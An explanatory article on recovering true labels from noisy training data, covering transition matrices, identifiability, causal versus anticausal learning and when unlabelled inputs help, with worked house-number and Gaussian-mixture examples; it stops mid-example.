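# Using causal structure to recover true labels from noisy data

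## What makes true labels hard to recover from noisy ones?

Learning with noisy labels is a branch of machine learning that deals with training data in which some labels are wrong. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually learns from labelled examples. Large datasets need many labels, so their makers often get them from crowd workers, search engines or other models, all of which make mistakes. Deep neural networks can memorise these mistakes along with the correct labels. Researchers therefore try to recover the true labels from the recorded ones.

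One family of methods recovers true labels from noisy ones using causal structure, meaning assumptions about which quantities in the data help produce which others. If an example's true category helped produce the example, then even unlabeled examples may hold some information about their categories. This information would help because noisy labels alone settle little about the true ones.

### Inputs, labels and flip rates

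*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with photographs of house numbers. Someone fixes a number plate to a front door, a Google Street View car photographs it, and an annotator later looks at the photograph and records a digit. The photograph is the input, X. The digit on the plate is the true label, Y, which the learner never observes. The annotator's digit is the noisy label, Ỹ.

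Even a perfect observer may not be able to tell which digit a blurred photograph shows, so the learner's target is the clean posterior, P(Y|X), which gives the probability of each possible true digit given the photograph. For a sharp photograph, nearly all of the probability falls on one digit, but for a blurred one it might be split between 5 and 8. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows how such a split can arise by adding speckles to an image of a handwritten 5 until its gaps fill in and it looks like an 8.

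The recorded labels let the learner estimate the noisy posterior P(Ỹ|X), the probability of each *recorded* digit given the photograph. The learner doesn't need many labels for the same photograph, because a classifier trained on the recorded labels pools information from similar photographs to estimate the posterior for each one.

Between the two posteriors stands the transition matrix, T(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that input x, if its true label is i, receives the noisy label j:

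Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x)

For ten digits, this is a ten-by-ten table whose rows each add up to one. With two classes, it is determined by two numbers, the flip rate of each class.

The simplest assumption about this table is that it is the same for every input. Under such class-conditional noise, a 5 gets the label 8 equally often whether the photograph is sharp or smeared. Under instance-dependent noise, the table may change from one input to the next. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) explain in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* that, with K classes, a learner has to estimate K² constants for class-conditional noise but K² functions of the input for instance-dependent noise. If the input is an image, it can have tens of thousands of dimensions or more.

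Class-conditional noise is still the standard assumption in much of the literature, as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) notes in adopting it. Human annotators do not seem to err that way. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles whose true classes are known. A single worker's label was wrong about 17 to 18% of the time. The team then sorted the images of each true class into five groups by visual similarity and tested whether all five groups had the same pattern of errors, as class-conditional noise requires. The groups of deer pictures, for instance, differed visibly in which wrong labels they received, and a statistical test rejected class-conditional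 noise with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure probably overstates the certainty, since the test repeated its measurements ten times on the same images and labels, but the direction of the result is hard to doubt.

An ordinary network that Wei and colleagues trained on the human labels was 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one they trained on artificial class-conditional errors with the same average flip rates. Some of the more elaborate training methods showed almost no gap.

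### One equation, too many unknowns

The noisy posterior follows from the clean posterior and the transition matrix by the ordinary rules of probability. To find the chance that x receives the label j, take each possible true class i, multiply its probability by the chance that it gets recorded as j, and add up:

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) · P(Y = i | x)

The learner can estimate the left-hand side, but everything on the right is unknown. With K classes, the left-hand side has K − 1 free numbers, because probabilities add up to one. The right-hand side has K − 1 unknowns in the clean posterior and K(K − 1) in the matrix, or K² − 1 in total. For the ten digits, that makes 9 known numbers and 99 unknown ones, and the gap is the same for every photograph.

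Two classes are enough to show the damage. Suppose the plate can only carry an 8 (class 1) or a 5 (class 0), and that 70% of the labels for photographs like x are 8. Write ρ₁ for the rate at which true 8s get recorded as 5, and ρ₀ for the rate at which true 5s get recorded as 8. The equation becomes

0.7 = (1 − ρ₁) · P(Y = 1 | x) + ρ₀ · P(Y = 0 | x)

which is a single equation in three unknowns. If nobody makes mistakes, both flip rates are zero and the clean posterior for an 8 is 0.7. But suppose instead that annotators never misread an 8 and misread a 5 in 45.5% of cases. Then a clean posterior of 0.45 fits equally well: the true 8s contribute 0.45, the misread 5s contribute 0.55 × 0.455, or about 0.25, and the total is again 0.7. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give two more combinations that lead to the same 70%.

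| Probability that the true digit is 8 | 8s recorded as 5 | 5s recorded as 8 | Labels that read 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 × 0.70 = 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 × 1.00 = 70% |
| 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.233 ≈ 70% |
| 45% | 0% | 45.5% | 0.45 × 1.00 + 0.55 × 0.455 ≈ 70% |

The digit is more likely an 8 in the first three rows and a 5 in the last, even though annotators label each digit correctly more often than not. The majority label can therefore be the less likely class even when both flip rates are below one half.

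How far can the answer move? Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, turn the equation around to express the clean posterior in terms of the rest:

P(Y = 1 | x) = (P(Ỹ = 1 | x) − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

The two flip rates are assumed to add up to less than one, since at exactly one the noisy label would carry no information about the true one. If the noisy label is 8 with probability 0.7 and both flip rates are below one half, the probability that the true label is 8 could be anything from just above 0.4 up to 1. If only the sum of the flip rates is restricted, that probability could even be zero, because the true label could always be 5, with 70% of the 5s recorded as 8.

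The most common noisy label at an input x identifies the likelier true class in two special cases. In the first, there are two classes, and their flip rates at x are equal and below one half. Menon and colleagues prove that the result then holds even if the common rate varies from input to input. In the second, x leaves no doubt about the true class. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, point out that the most common label is then correct if the noise leaves that class unchanged more often than it turns it into any other one class. The difficulty therefore arises mainly when inputs are ambiguous and some errors are more likely than others. Both conditions are common in human annotation. Wei and colleagues' workers preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer" when the pictures were unclear.

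### What "identifiable" means

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. In the house-number case, different values of the clean posterior and the transition matrix lead to the same distribution of data, so neither is identifiable at x. A larger dataset would make the 70% figure more precise but would not rule out any of the four rows of the table.

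The definition usually allows a mild exception. If annotators recorded every 5 as an 8 and every 8 as a 5, the data would look just like data from perfect annotators in a world where the two digits had swapped names. Liu and colleagues therefore require uniqueness only up to such a renaming of the classes. A condition like Menon and colleagues' limit on the flip rates then determines which name goes with which class, at least when there are two classes.

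Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give a three-class example in which two quite different transition matrices are consistent with the same noisy posterior. The clean probability of the leading class is about 0.59 under one matrix and 0.70 under the other. The same class leads in both cases, so a learner using the wrong matrix would still name the most likely class correctly but would misreport its probability.

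Assuming that the noise is class-conditional helps a good deal, because all inputs then share one matrix of flip rates and can be analyzed together, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose the noisy posterior for an 8 ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across all the photographs. This is consistent with no noise, in which case the clean posterior has the same range. It is also consistent with annotators misreading 20% of the 5s as 8s and 10% of the 8s as 5s, whatever the photograph, in which case the clean posterior ranges from 0 to 1. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states more generally that class-conditional flip rates are not identifiable without further structural assumptions.

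The classic further assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are inputs that belong to a known class with certainty. For a photograph that is definitely a 5, the clean posterior puts all its weight on 5, so the sum in the equation reduces to a single term and the noisy posterior equals the matrix's row for 5s. Under class-conditional noise, that row also holds for every other photograph. Under instance-dependent noise, it holds only for the photograph it came from, where it is least useful because the true class is already certain.

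Knowing the transition matrix would not remove the practical difficulties either. Feng and colleagues gave a standard correction method the exact matrix and trained it for a long time. Its test accuracy rose early on, then fell to the level of training without correction as the network memorised individual noisy labels. Identifiability concerns what could be determined from unlimited data, so a working method also has to cope with a finite sample.

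Some methods for instance-dependent noise assume that flip rates are capped, that errors become more common towards the boundary between classes, or that the noise depends on parts of the image. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that similar inputs have similar transition matrices in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*. Other methods collect extra information, such as a confidence score for each label or several independent labels for each input. Yao and colleagues object that the assumptions about the noise are hard to verify from noisy data alone and may fail in practice. Their own proposal starts from how the photograph came about.

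### Reading a causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which a variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent random term. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the general form. For the house numbers, Yao and colleagues use four variables: the three from before and Z, which stands for everything else that shapes the picture, such as lighting, viewpoint and font. Z is a latent variable, one that nobody observes and the learner has to infer, and so is the true label. With U₁ to U₄ as the random terms, the model is:

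- Y = U₁
- Z = U₂
- X = f(Y, Z, U₃)
- Ỹ = g(X, Y, U₄)

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from Y and Z to X because the digit and the lighting both affect the photograph. Arrows also run from X and Y to Ỹ. There is no arrow between Y and Z, or from Z to Ỹ.

The missing arrows do most of the work. By the chain rule of probability, anyone can write the joint distribution of four variables as a product in which each variable depends on all the ones before it:

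P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | X, Y, Z)

That holds for any four variables in any order and assumes nothing. The graph permits a shorter product, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes:

P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | X, Y)

Two dependencies drop out of the factorization because the digit on the plate doesn't affect the lighting and, given the photograph and the true digit, the lighting doesn't affect the label the annotator records. Assuming class-conditional noise also removes the arrow from X to Ỹ, which turns the last factor into P(Ỹ | Y).

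*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a prediction task causal when the learner predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. The paper's causal example is using the sequence of a stretch of genetic material to predict how a cell will splice it. Both tasks involve predicting an output Y from an input X, but the paper argues that they differ in what unlabelled inputs can teach the learner. The argument assumes the independent mechanisms principle, which states that the distribution of a cause and the process turning it into its effect carry no information about each other.

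The causal direction is not always clear from the subject matter. For language tasks, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) bases it on how the data was produced. If annotators read existing texts and then labeled them, the text is the cause and the label is the effect. If a text was produced in response to a prompt and the learner has to predict the prompt, the task is anticausal. Some tasks, such as machine translation, often mix both kinds of data.

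House numbers are anticausal, so the learner can also make assumptions about how digits produce photographs. In the equation above, the clean posterior could take any value for which some transition matrix would produce the observed noisy labels. In the causal model, it also depends on P(Y), how common 5s and 8s are, and P(X | Y, Z), what photographs of each look like. Yao and colleagues let the noise depend on the input and instead assume that photographs of any one digit vary in only a few underlying ways. A clean posterior of 0.45 at x then has to be consistent with both the 70% of labels that read 8 and a plausible account of how 5s and 8s come to look as they do.

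## Why would inputs carry information about their labels?

Label noise does not change the inputs, so a learner with enough of them can estimate their distribution, P(X), however unreliable the annotators were. This estimate helps recover the clean posterior, P(Y|X), only if the two distributions are related. Most work on that relationship comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trains on a few correctly labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Schölkopf and colleagues argued that the unlabelled examples can help if the label causes the input, but not if the input causes the label.

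### The argument from independent mechanisms

The argument starts with a structural causal model of two variables, a cause C and its effect E = φ(C, N), where N is independent noise and no hidden variable influences both C and E. The function and the noise together determine P(E|C), which the paper calls the mechanism. By the independent mechanisms principle, P(C) contains no information about P(E|C) or the reverse, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In the splicing example, genetic sequences differ between species, so P(C) varies, but the splicing machinery is plausibly much the same, so P(E|C) stays nearly constant.

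The joint distribution of an input and its label factorizes in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can always be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), but only one of these separates the cause from the mechanism. If the input causes the label, it is P(X)P(Y|X), and P(X) and P(Y|X) then contain no information about each other. Unlabelled inputs therefore improve the learner's estimate of P(X), but not its estimate of P(Y|X), which is the one it needs.

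If the label causes the input, as with house numbers, the independent pieces are P(Y) and P(X|Y). The two quantities that matter to the learner both depend on both pieces:

P(X) = Σᵢ P(Y = i) · P(X | Y = i)

P(Y = i | X) = P(Y = i) · P(X | Y = i) / P(X)

Suppose a city switches to a typeface in which 5s look more like 8s. This changes P(X|Y), the distribution of photographs for each digit, which in turn changes both the overall distribution of photographs, P(X), and the label probabilities, P(Y|X), for many of them. Because P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on P(X|Y), they generally contain information about each other, so a better estimate of P(X) may improve the estimate of P(Y|X).

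*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) gives a short Bayesian version of the causal half. Let θ be the parameters of the cause's distribution and ψ those of the mechanism. The probability of an unlabelled cause depends only on θ, so if the learner's prior beliefs about θ and ψ are independent, its updated beliefs about ψ depend only on the labelled pairs. If the learner instead started out believing that θ and ψ are similar, unlabelled causes would shift its beliefs about ψ, but only because of the prior. In the paper's simulations, where the true θ and ψ were unrelated, priors that linked the two slowed learning, and adding unlabelled causes slowed it further.

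### What "information" means here

The principle concerns two distributions, not two variables. Digits and photographs depend on each other statistically whichever causes the other, or there would be nothing to learn. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, use a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Two distributions are algorithmically independent if describing them together takes no less space than describing each one separately:

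K(P(C, E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)), up to a constant

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can check this equation directly, and a practical test needs some narrower measure of dependence.

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, propose one for a very simple setting. Cause and effect both lie between 0 and 1, and the effect is an increasing, invertible function of the cause, e = f(c), with no noise. Independence here means that the places where the cause is common are not systematically the places where f is steep:

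Cov(log f′(c), p(c)) = 0

The covariance treats all points between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Write g for the inverse function, which predicts the cause from the effect. Daniušis and colleagues prove that the corresponding covariance in the backward direction cannot be negative:

Cov(log g′(e), p(e)) ≥ 0

It is zero only if f is the identity, so that effect and cause are equal.

For example, let the cause be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and let e = c². Half of the causes lie below 0.5, so half of the effects lie below 0.25. The effects cluster near zero, where f is flat and its inverse g is steep. The forward covariance is zero because p(c) is constant, while the backward covariance is 0.5. Someone who had seen only the effects could make a reasonable guess about where g is steep, which is the kind of information semi-supervised learning needs.

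The theorem shows that the backward dependence exists in one simple, noise-free case, but it gives no estimate of its strength for images. Daniušis and colleagues call the justification for the zero covariance the "most delicate part" of their theory. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) limits the practical use of the approach to relations with little noise and strong curvature. Janzing, Steudel and colleagues write in *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) that the dependences in the noisy case are not yet well understood. House numbers are far from the simple case, since a single digit can produce countless photographs.

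Semi-supervised classification methods usually assume a more specific link. Many assume that inputs in the same cluster share a label, or that the boundary between classes runs through regions where inputs are rare. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that both assumptions connect a property of P(X) to a property of P(Y|X), so they would be unjustified if the two distributions were unrelated.

*On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof that covers classification. It analyses how far a learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, given m labelled and n unlabelled examples. If the input causes the label, this excess shrinks in proportion to k/m, where k is the number of possible input values, regardless of n. If the label causes the input, the excess shrinks in proportion to (k′ + 1)/(m + n), where k′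 is the number of classes, so an unlabelled example helps as much as a labelled one, constants aside.

This result needs strong assumptions. The learner has to know the family of distributions that the data come from, and the unlabelled inputs have to determine that family's parameters uniquely. Wu and colleagues note that some common families fail this second condition and that others, such as Gaussians, meet it only up to swapping the class names. The proof also assumes that cause and mechanism are independent, and it doesn't establish whether this holds in real data.

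### Evidence from published results

Schölkopf and colleagues took three published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary learning and sorted their datasets by causal direction, without running new experiments. They classified a dataset as causal if the dependence seemed to run mainly from the inputs to the label, and as anticausal if at least one input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. They put datasets they could not classify either way in a third group.

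The first comparison covered 11 semi-supervised methods on eight benchmark datasets, using 100 labelled examples from each dataset. The unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal datasets but made no significant difference on the only causal one. The second covered 26 datasets and a single method, self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and then retrains on them. Self-training reduced the error on several anticausal datasets but did not significantly reduce it on the three causal ones. So for classification, the claim that unlabelled data do not help in causal tasks was based on four datasets.

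The third comparison was about predicting numbers, and the team assigned the causal directions before analysing the results. Of 31 datasets, they judged seven anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets, with a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for a two-sided test of this kind on seven datasets. On the nine causal datasets there was usually little improvement, and the p-value was 0.65. The causal result is weaker evidence than the anticausal one, because failing to detect a gain in nine datasets doesn't show that there is none. The team did not test whether the two groups differ from each other, and they describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective.

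*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* repeats the comparison for language tasks, with more data. Summarizing and parsing count as causal because the text came before the summary or parse, while predicting a review's sentiment counts as anticausal because the reviewer's opinion came before the text. The paper compiles published results for 55 causal and 50 anticausal cases. Semi-supervised learning improved results by an average of 0.04 points in the causal cases and 1.70 points in the anticausal cases (p = 0.011 for the difference).

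The causal cases varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabelled data must have helped or hurt considerably in many of them. The groups also differ in more than causal direction, since a summary or a parse is more complicated than a single sentiment category. According to the paper, selection bias and differences in how much effort researchers had put into each task could have inflated the gap.

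To control the causal direction, the team also built an artificial task. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise, such as masked or shuffled words, to whichever of the two texts was to be the effect. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlabelled data raised the score by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two causal versions of the task and by 38 points in both anticausal versions. The direction of this result fits the principle, but its size may be partly due to the method, because the semi-supervised training also trained the model to remove noise from text, which the anticausal task required.

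A further experiment tested the principle more directly, using file compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. If cause and mechanism share no information, encoding the original text first and the translation second should take less space than the reverse. This was true for five of six sets of human translations. For English texts translated into Spanish, for example, the causal order took 2,080 kilobits and the other order 2,427. The exception was French translated into English, where the causal order took 759 kilobits and the other order 703. The paper suggests that this dataset may have been too small, or that the grammar and meaning shared by both languages act as a hidden common cause.

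The principle also predicts that a model of a causal task will adapt more easily to new kinds of input, because the mechanism stays the same when P(X) changes. Methods for adapting a model to a new domain gained 5.2 points in 22 causal cases from the literature and 1.3 points in 11 anticausal cases (p = 0.023). The sample is small, but because this prediction runs in the opposite direction from the first, a general tendency for anticausal tasks to benefit more from extra techniques would not explain both results.

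### Inputs that mix causes and effects

Many inputs are neither purely causes nor purely effects of the label. A doctor diagnosing a disease looks at risk factors, such as age and smoking, and at symptoms and test results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues extend the argument to such cases by splitting the input into causes X_C and effects X_E. The causal factorization is

P(X_C) · P(Y | X_C) · P(X_E | Y, X_C)

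The principle implies that the distribution of the causes, P(X_C), contains no information about the other two factors, which are all we need for a diagnosis. The rest of the unlabelled data's distribution is P(X_E|X_C), the distribution of symptoms among people with given risk factors. It depends on both of the factors needed for a diagnosis, so any useful information in the unlabelled data must be in P(X_E|X_C).

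They illustrate this with an extreme case in which the effect is a noisy copy of the label. Learning to predict the copy from the causes then requires predicting the label, so unlabelled data are nearly as good as labelled data. An annotator's noisy label could serve as the copy, although the rates at which it flips the true label would still be unknown.

The split also changes which inputs a learner should group together. Suppose the symptoms rise with a risk factor along one straight line for healthy people and along another for sick people. Two healthy people at opposite ends of their line are far apart in the data, so a method that groups nearby points could put them in different classes. In one such example, standard methods got almost half of the labels wrong. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead group points by which line explains them better.

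They tested several methods on three artificial and two medical datasets, with 10 or 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples per run. Only conditional self-learning, one of their own methods, beat an ordinary supervised classifier on all five datasets. On the heart disease data it reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the supervised classifier. A standard semi-supervised method that didn't use causal structure did slightly better, at 74.6%. Two other causal methods did worse than the supervised classifier on these data, presumably because the real relationships did not have the form the methods assumed.

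Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, cover a wider range of graphs. An effect of the label may have other causes, and knowing these also helps predict the label. If a test result depends on both the disease and the laboratory's equipment, for instance, knowing the equipment makes the result easier to interpret. Moore and colleagues list seven graphs with different combinations of causes, effects and other causes of the effects. For each graph, they train a generative model with the same structure, use it to produce artificial labelled examples, and train a classifier on these together with the real ones. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over 100 simulated datasets per graph. Where they ran two variants, it shows the better one.

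| What the inputs are | Accuracy with 40 labels | Gain from 10,000 unlabelled examples | Gain if those examples had labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 62.7% | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| Effects only | 88.9% | +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Causes, effects and other causes of the effects | 70.3% | +22.1 | +27.7 |

When the inputs are only causes of the label, the gain from unlabelled examples is too small to distinguish from zero, as the principle predicts. When the inputs are only effects, unlabelled examples provide about a third of the improvement that labelling them would have brought, and in the mixed graph they provide about four fifths. These conditions are favourable because the method was given the true graph. On two real datasets, one on breast tumours and one on signalling proteins in cells, the gains were about two points.

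The simulations in which all inputs are effects of the label also show that an anticausal task does not guarantee an improvement. Of seven standard methods with results for that graph, one gained 3.3 points, slightly more than Moore and colleagues' own method. The other six gained less than a point or lost accuracy. A method benefits from the link between P(X) and P(Y|X) only if it assumes the right kind of link.

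### How far the argument reaches

The independent mechanisms principle is an assumption about typical cases, and it has exceptions. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* describes a teacher who adjusts a question to the student who will answer it, so that the questions contain information about how the answers are produced. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention, as other exceptions, mechanisms that evolved together and hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the label. Such a hidden variable can make unlabelled data useful even if the inputs are causes, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues put datasets with one in the anticausal group.

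Unlabelled inputs can help in a causal task even when the principle holds perfectly. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states that semi-supervised learning "should be impossible for causal learning problems", but this is only true of learning P(Y|X) itself. Researchers usually measure success by average error, which also depends on P(X). For example, a learner that fits a straight line to a curved relationship cannot be right everywhere, but unlabelled inputs show where most future inputs will fall, so it can choose the line that fits best there. This lowers its average error, although it has learned nothing new about the relationship. Geiger and Kern add that with complicated inputs such as text or speech, unlabelled examples can help a network represent the inputs better, which may improve predictions in causal tasks too. An improvement from unlabelled data is therefore not,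 by itself, good evidence that the labels caused the inputs.

For noisy labels, the most important limit is that P(X) can be informative about the clean posterior without identifying it. Suppose that Y is a number instead of a class, and that the input is the true value plus some noise, X = Y + N, where Y and N both follow a bell curve around zero. If Y and N each have a variance of 0.5, the inputs have a variance of 1, and the best estimate of Y is half of X. If Y has a variance of 0.9 and N a variance of 0.1, the inputs have the same distribution as before, but the best estimate is nine tenths of X. Y causes X in both cases. A learner that roughly knew the amount of noise could use the variance of the inputs to narrow down the answer, but no number of unlabelled inputs would determine it. Such data don't reveal the causal direction either. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes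 that for relationships of this kind, a model in which X causes Y fits the joint distribution of X and Y equally well.

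## How much can unlabelled inputs settle by themselves?

In the example of a true value plus noise, the inputs could not reveal the amount of noise, because adding two independent bell curves produces another bell curve. Classes can leave clearer traces. If the true label causes the input and there are two classes, the distribution of the inputs is a mixture with one component per class:

P(x) = π · P₁(x) + (1 − π) · P₀(x)

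Here π is the share of inputs that belong to class 1, and P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of inputs within each class. A learner that could split the mixture into these parts could compute the clean posterior with Bayes' rule. Whether it can split the mixture depends on what it may assume about the parts.

### Two normal classes

Suppose that each input is a single number, that the two classes are equally common, and that their inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −2 and 2. The inputs then form two humps that barely overlap. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that two different finite mixtures of normal distributions never have the same overall distribution. A learner that knows the classes are normal can therefore recover both components from enough unlabelled inputs, and the clean posterior follows:

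P(Y = 1 | x) = P₁(x) / (P₁(x) + P₀(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x))

An input of 0.5, for example, belongs to the right-hand class with probability 88%. But we can't tell from the inputs whether that is class 1. If we swapped the two classes' names, the inputs would look the same, but the probability of class 1 at 0.5 would be 12% instead of 88%.

The means are easy to find here. The inputs have an overall variance of 5, and the variance within each class accounts for 1 of that. The other 4 is the squared distance of each mean from zero, so the means must be −2 and 2. This method only works if the learner already knows the variance within each class and the class sizes, whereas Teicher's theorem does not require the learner to know either. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) analyse a version of the method for inputs with many dimensions,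 where the learner first finds the direction in which the inputs vary most.

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples*, study how the error falls as correct labels are added, assuming an identifiable mixture and unlimited unlabelled inputs. With no labels, the error is 50%, since the learner can only guess which class name belongs to which region. A single labelled example reduces the error to 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. The learner gives that example's label to the whole region in which it lies. This names the regions wrongly with probability R*, because the example may be a stray from the other class. The error is R* if the names are right and 1 − R* if they are wrong, which averages to 2R*(1 − R*). Further labels close the remaining gap to R* exponentially fast.

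Castelli and Cover's formulas give the figures below for two equally common classes, each normally distributed with variance 1. The last column shows the long-run rate, which applies when there are already many labels.

| Class means | Lowest possible error | Error with one label | Share of the remaining gap closed by each further label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 86% |
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% | 39% |
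| −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% | 42.7% | 12% |

Overlap between the classes also makes a limited number of unlabelled inputs less useful. Țifrea and colleagues consider two normal classes whose means lie at a distance s on either side of zero. For s up to 1, an unlabelled example is worth about s² labelled ones, constants aside. That is a quarter of a labelled example at s = 0.5 and a hundredth at s = 0.1. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) finds that when the classes are well separated, learning without labels does roughly as well as learning with them, so labels add little beyond naming the classes.

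### Why the causal graph alone identifies nothing

All of this relied on knowing the shape of each class. Suppose the learner knows only the graph, in which the label causes the input. Take any function h(x) with values between 0 and 1, let π be its average over all inputs, and define

P₁(x) = h(x) · P(x) / π

P₀(x) = (1 − h(x)) · P(x) / (1 − π)

As long as π is neither 0 nor 1, both of these are proper distributions, and mixing them in the proportions π and 1 − π gives exactly P(x). They also fit the anticausal graph, since one could generate the data by first drawing a label and then an input from that label's distribution. The clean posterior at x would then be h(x). Because h could be any function, every clean posterior fits the unlabelled inputs equally well. For house numbers, h could be 1 for blue plates and 0 for all others, or 0.5 for every photograph.

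*Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (Aragam, Dan and colleagues, 2018) gives the version of this argument in which h is always 0 or 1, so any division of the inputs yields a valid set of classes. It also gives an example in which the shapes of the classes are restricted. Three normal humps can also be read as two classes, one with a single hump and one with two, in three different ways. The ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the number of classes, the classes have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, and their means are far apart. Suppose that photographs of 1s, plain 7s and 7s with a crossbar form three clusters. If the learner knows only that there are two digits, the inputs don't show whether the plain 7s belong with the crossed 7s or with the 1s.

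Noisy labels do not solve this problem if the classes can have any shape. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* gives an example with class-conditional noise. Applied to house numbers, the example replaces the true distribution of 8s with a blend that contains a few 5s. If the recorded labels already contain some errors, this blend with slightly different flip rates produces exactly the same distribution of photographs and recorded labels.

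To exclude such blends, the paper assumes that the logarithm of P₁(x)/P₀(x) is a linear function of known features of the input. In the normal example this logarithm is 4x, a straight line. Blending 5% of class 0 into class 1 would make the line level off on the left. Given this assumption, class-conditional noise and some regularity conditions, the paper proves that the class distributions, the flip rates and even the class names are identifiable.

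### Restrictions that help

Teicher assumes a family of distributions, which is a strong restriction, since photographs of a digit are unlikely to follow a normal distribution or any other simple one. Aragam and colleagues instead rely on the classes being separated. Their method approximates the distribution of the inputs with many normal components and groups these into as many clusters as there are classes. If the classes are far enough apart for this grouping to succeed, and some regularity conditions hold, the classes are identifiable even though each can have almost any shape. In the example with the 7s, such a method would have to put the plain 7s in whichever cluster they resemble more, which could be the 1s.

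Another restriction is that the inputs of a class vary in only a few underlying ways, so they lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Yao and colleagues assume this in their model of house numbers. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) found some support for it in images in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They ran photographs through networks trained on other images and clustered the resulting features. Most clustering methods worked best after mapping the features to such a surface.

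Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded in 2008 that unlabelled examples cannot improve the guarantees on how many labelled examples a learner needs, unless one makes very strong assumptions about the labels.

A wrong restriction can also do harm. Two equally common normal classes with variance 1 and means of −0.8 and 0.8 combine into a distribution with a single peak at zero. The best boundary between the classes is also at zero, where inputs are most common. A method that looks for a boundary in a sparse region would put it somewhere else, but a method that assumes two normal classes could still find the right one.

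### Naming clusters with noisy labels

Suppose now that the inputs form well-separated clusters, one for each class. We then need the noisy labels only to match each cluster to its class, rather than to classify every input. If each label independently has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of 25 labels gives a cluster the wrong class about 15% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 2% of the time. With thousands of labels per class, such mistakes almost never happen.

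The first labels can also come from a mediocre classifier. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves that, for a range of two-class mixtures including Gaussian ones, self-training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error if the initial error is below a fixed threshold. Self-training uses the structure of the inputs to correct many of the initial mistakes.

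Naming clusters can even defeat instance-dependent noise. Suppose that 30% of the photographs of 5s are smeared, and that annotators record 80% of these as 8s but only 10% of the sharp ones. A classifier that learned to predict the recorded labels accurately would call the smeared 5s 8s. Over the whole class, however, only 31% of the labels are wrong:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

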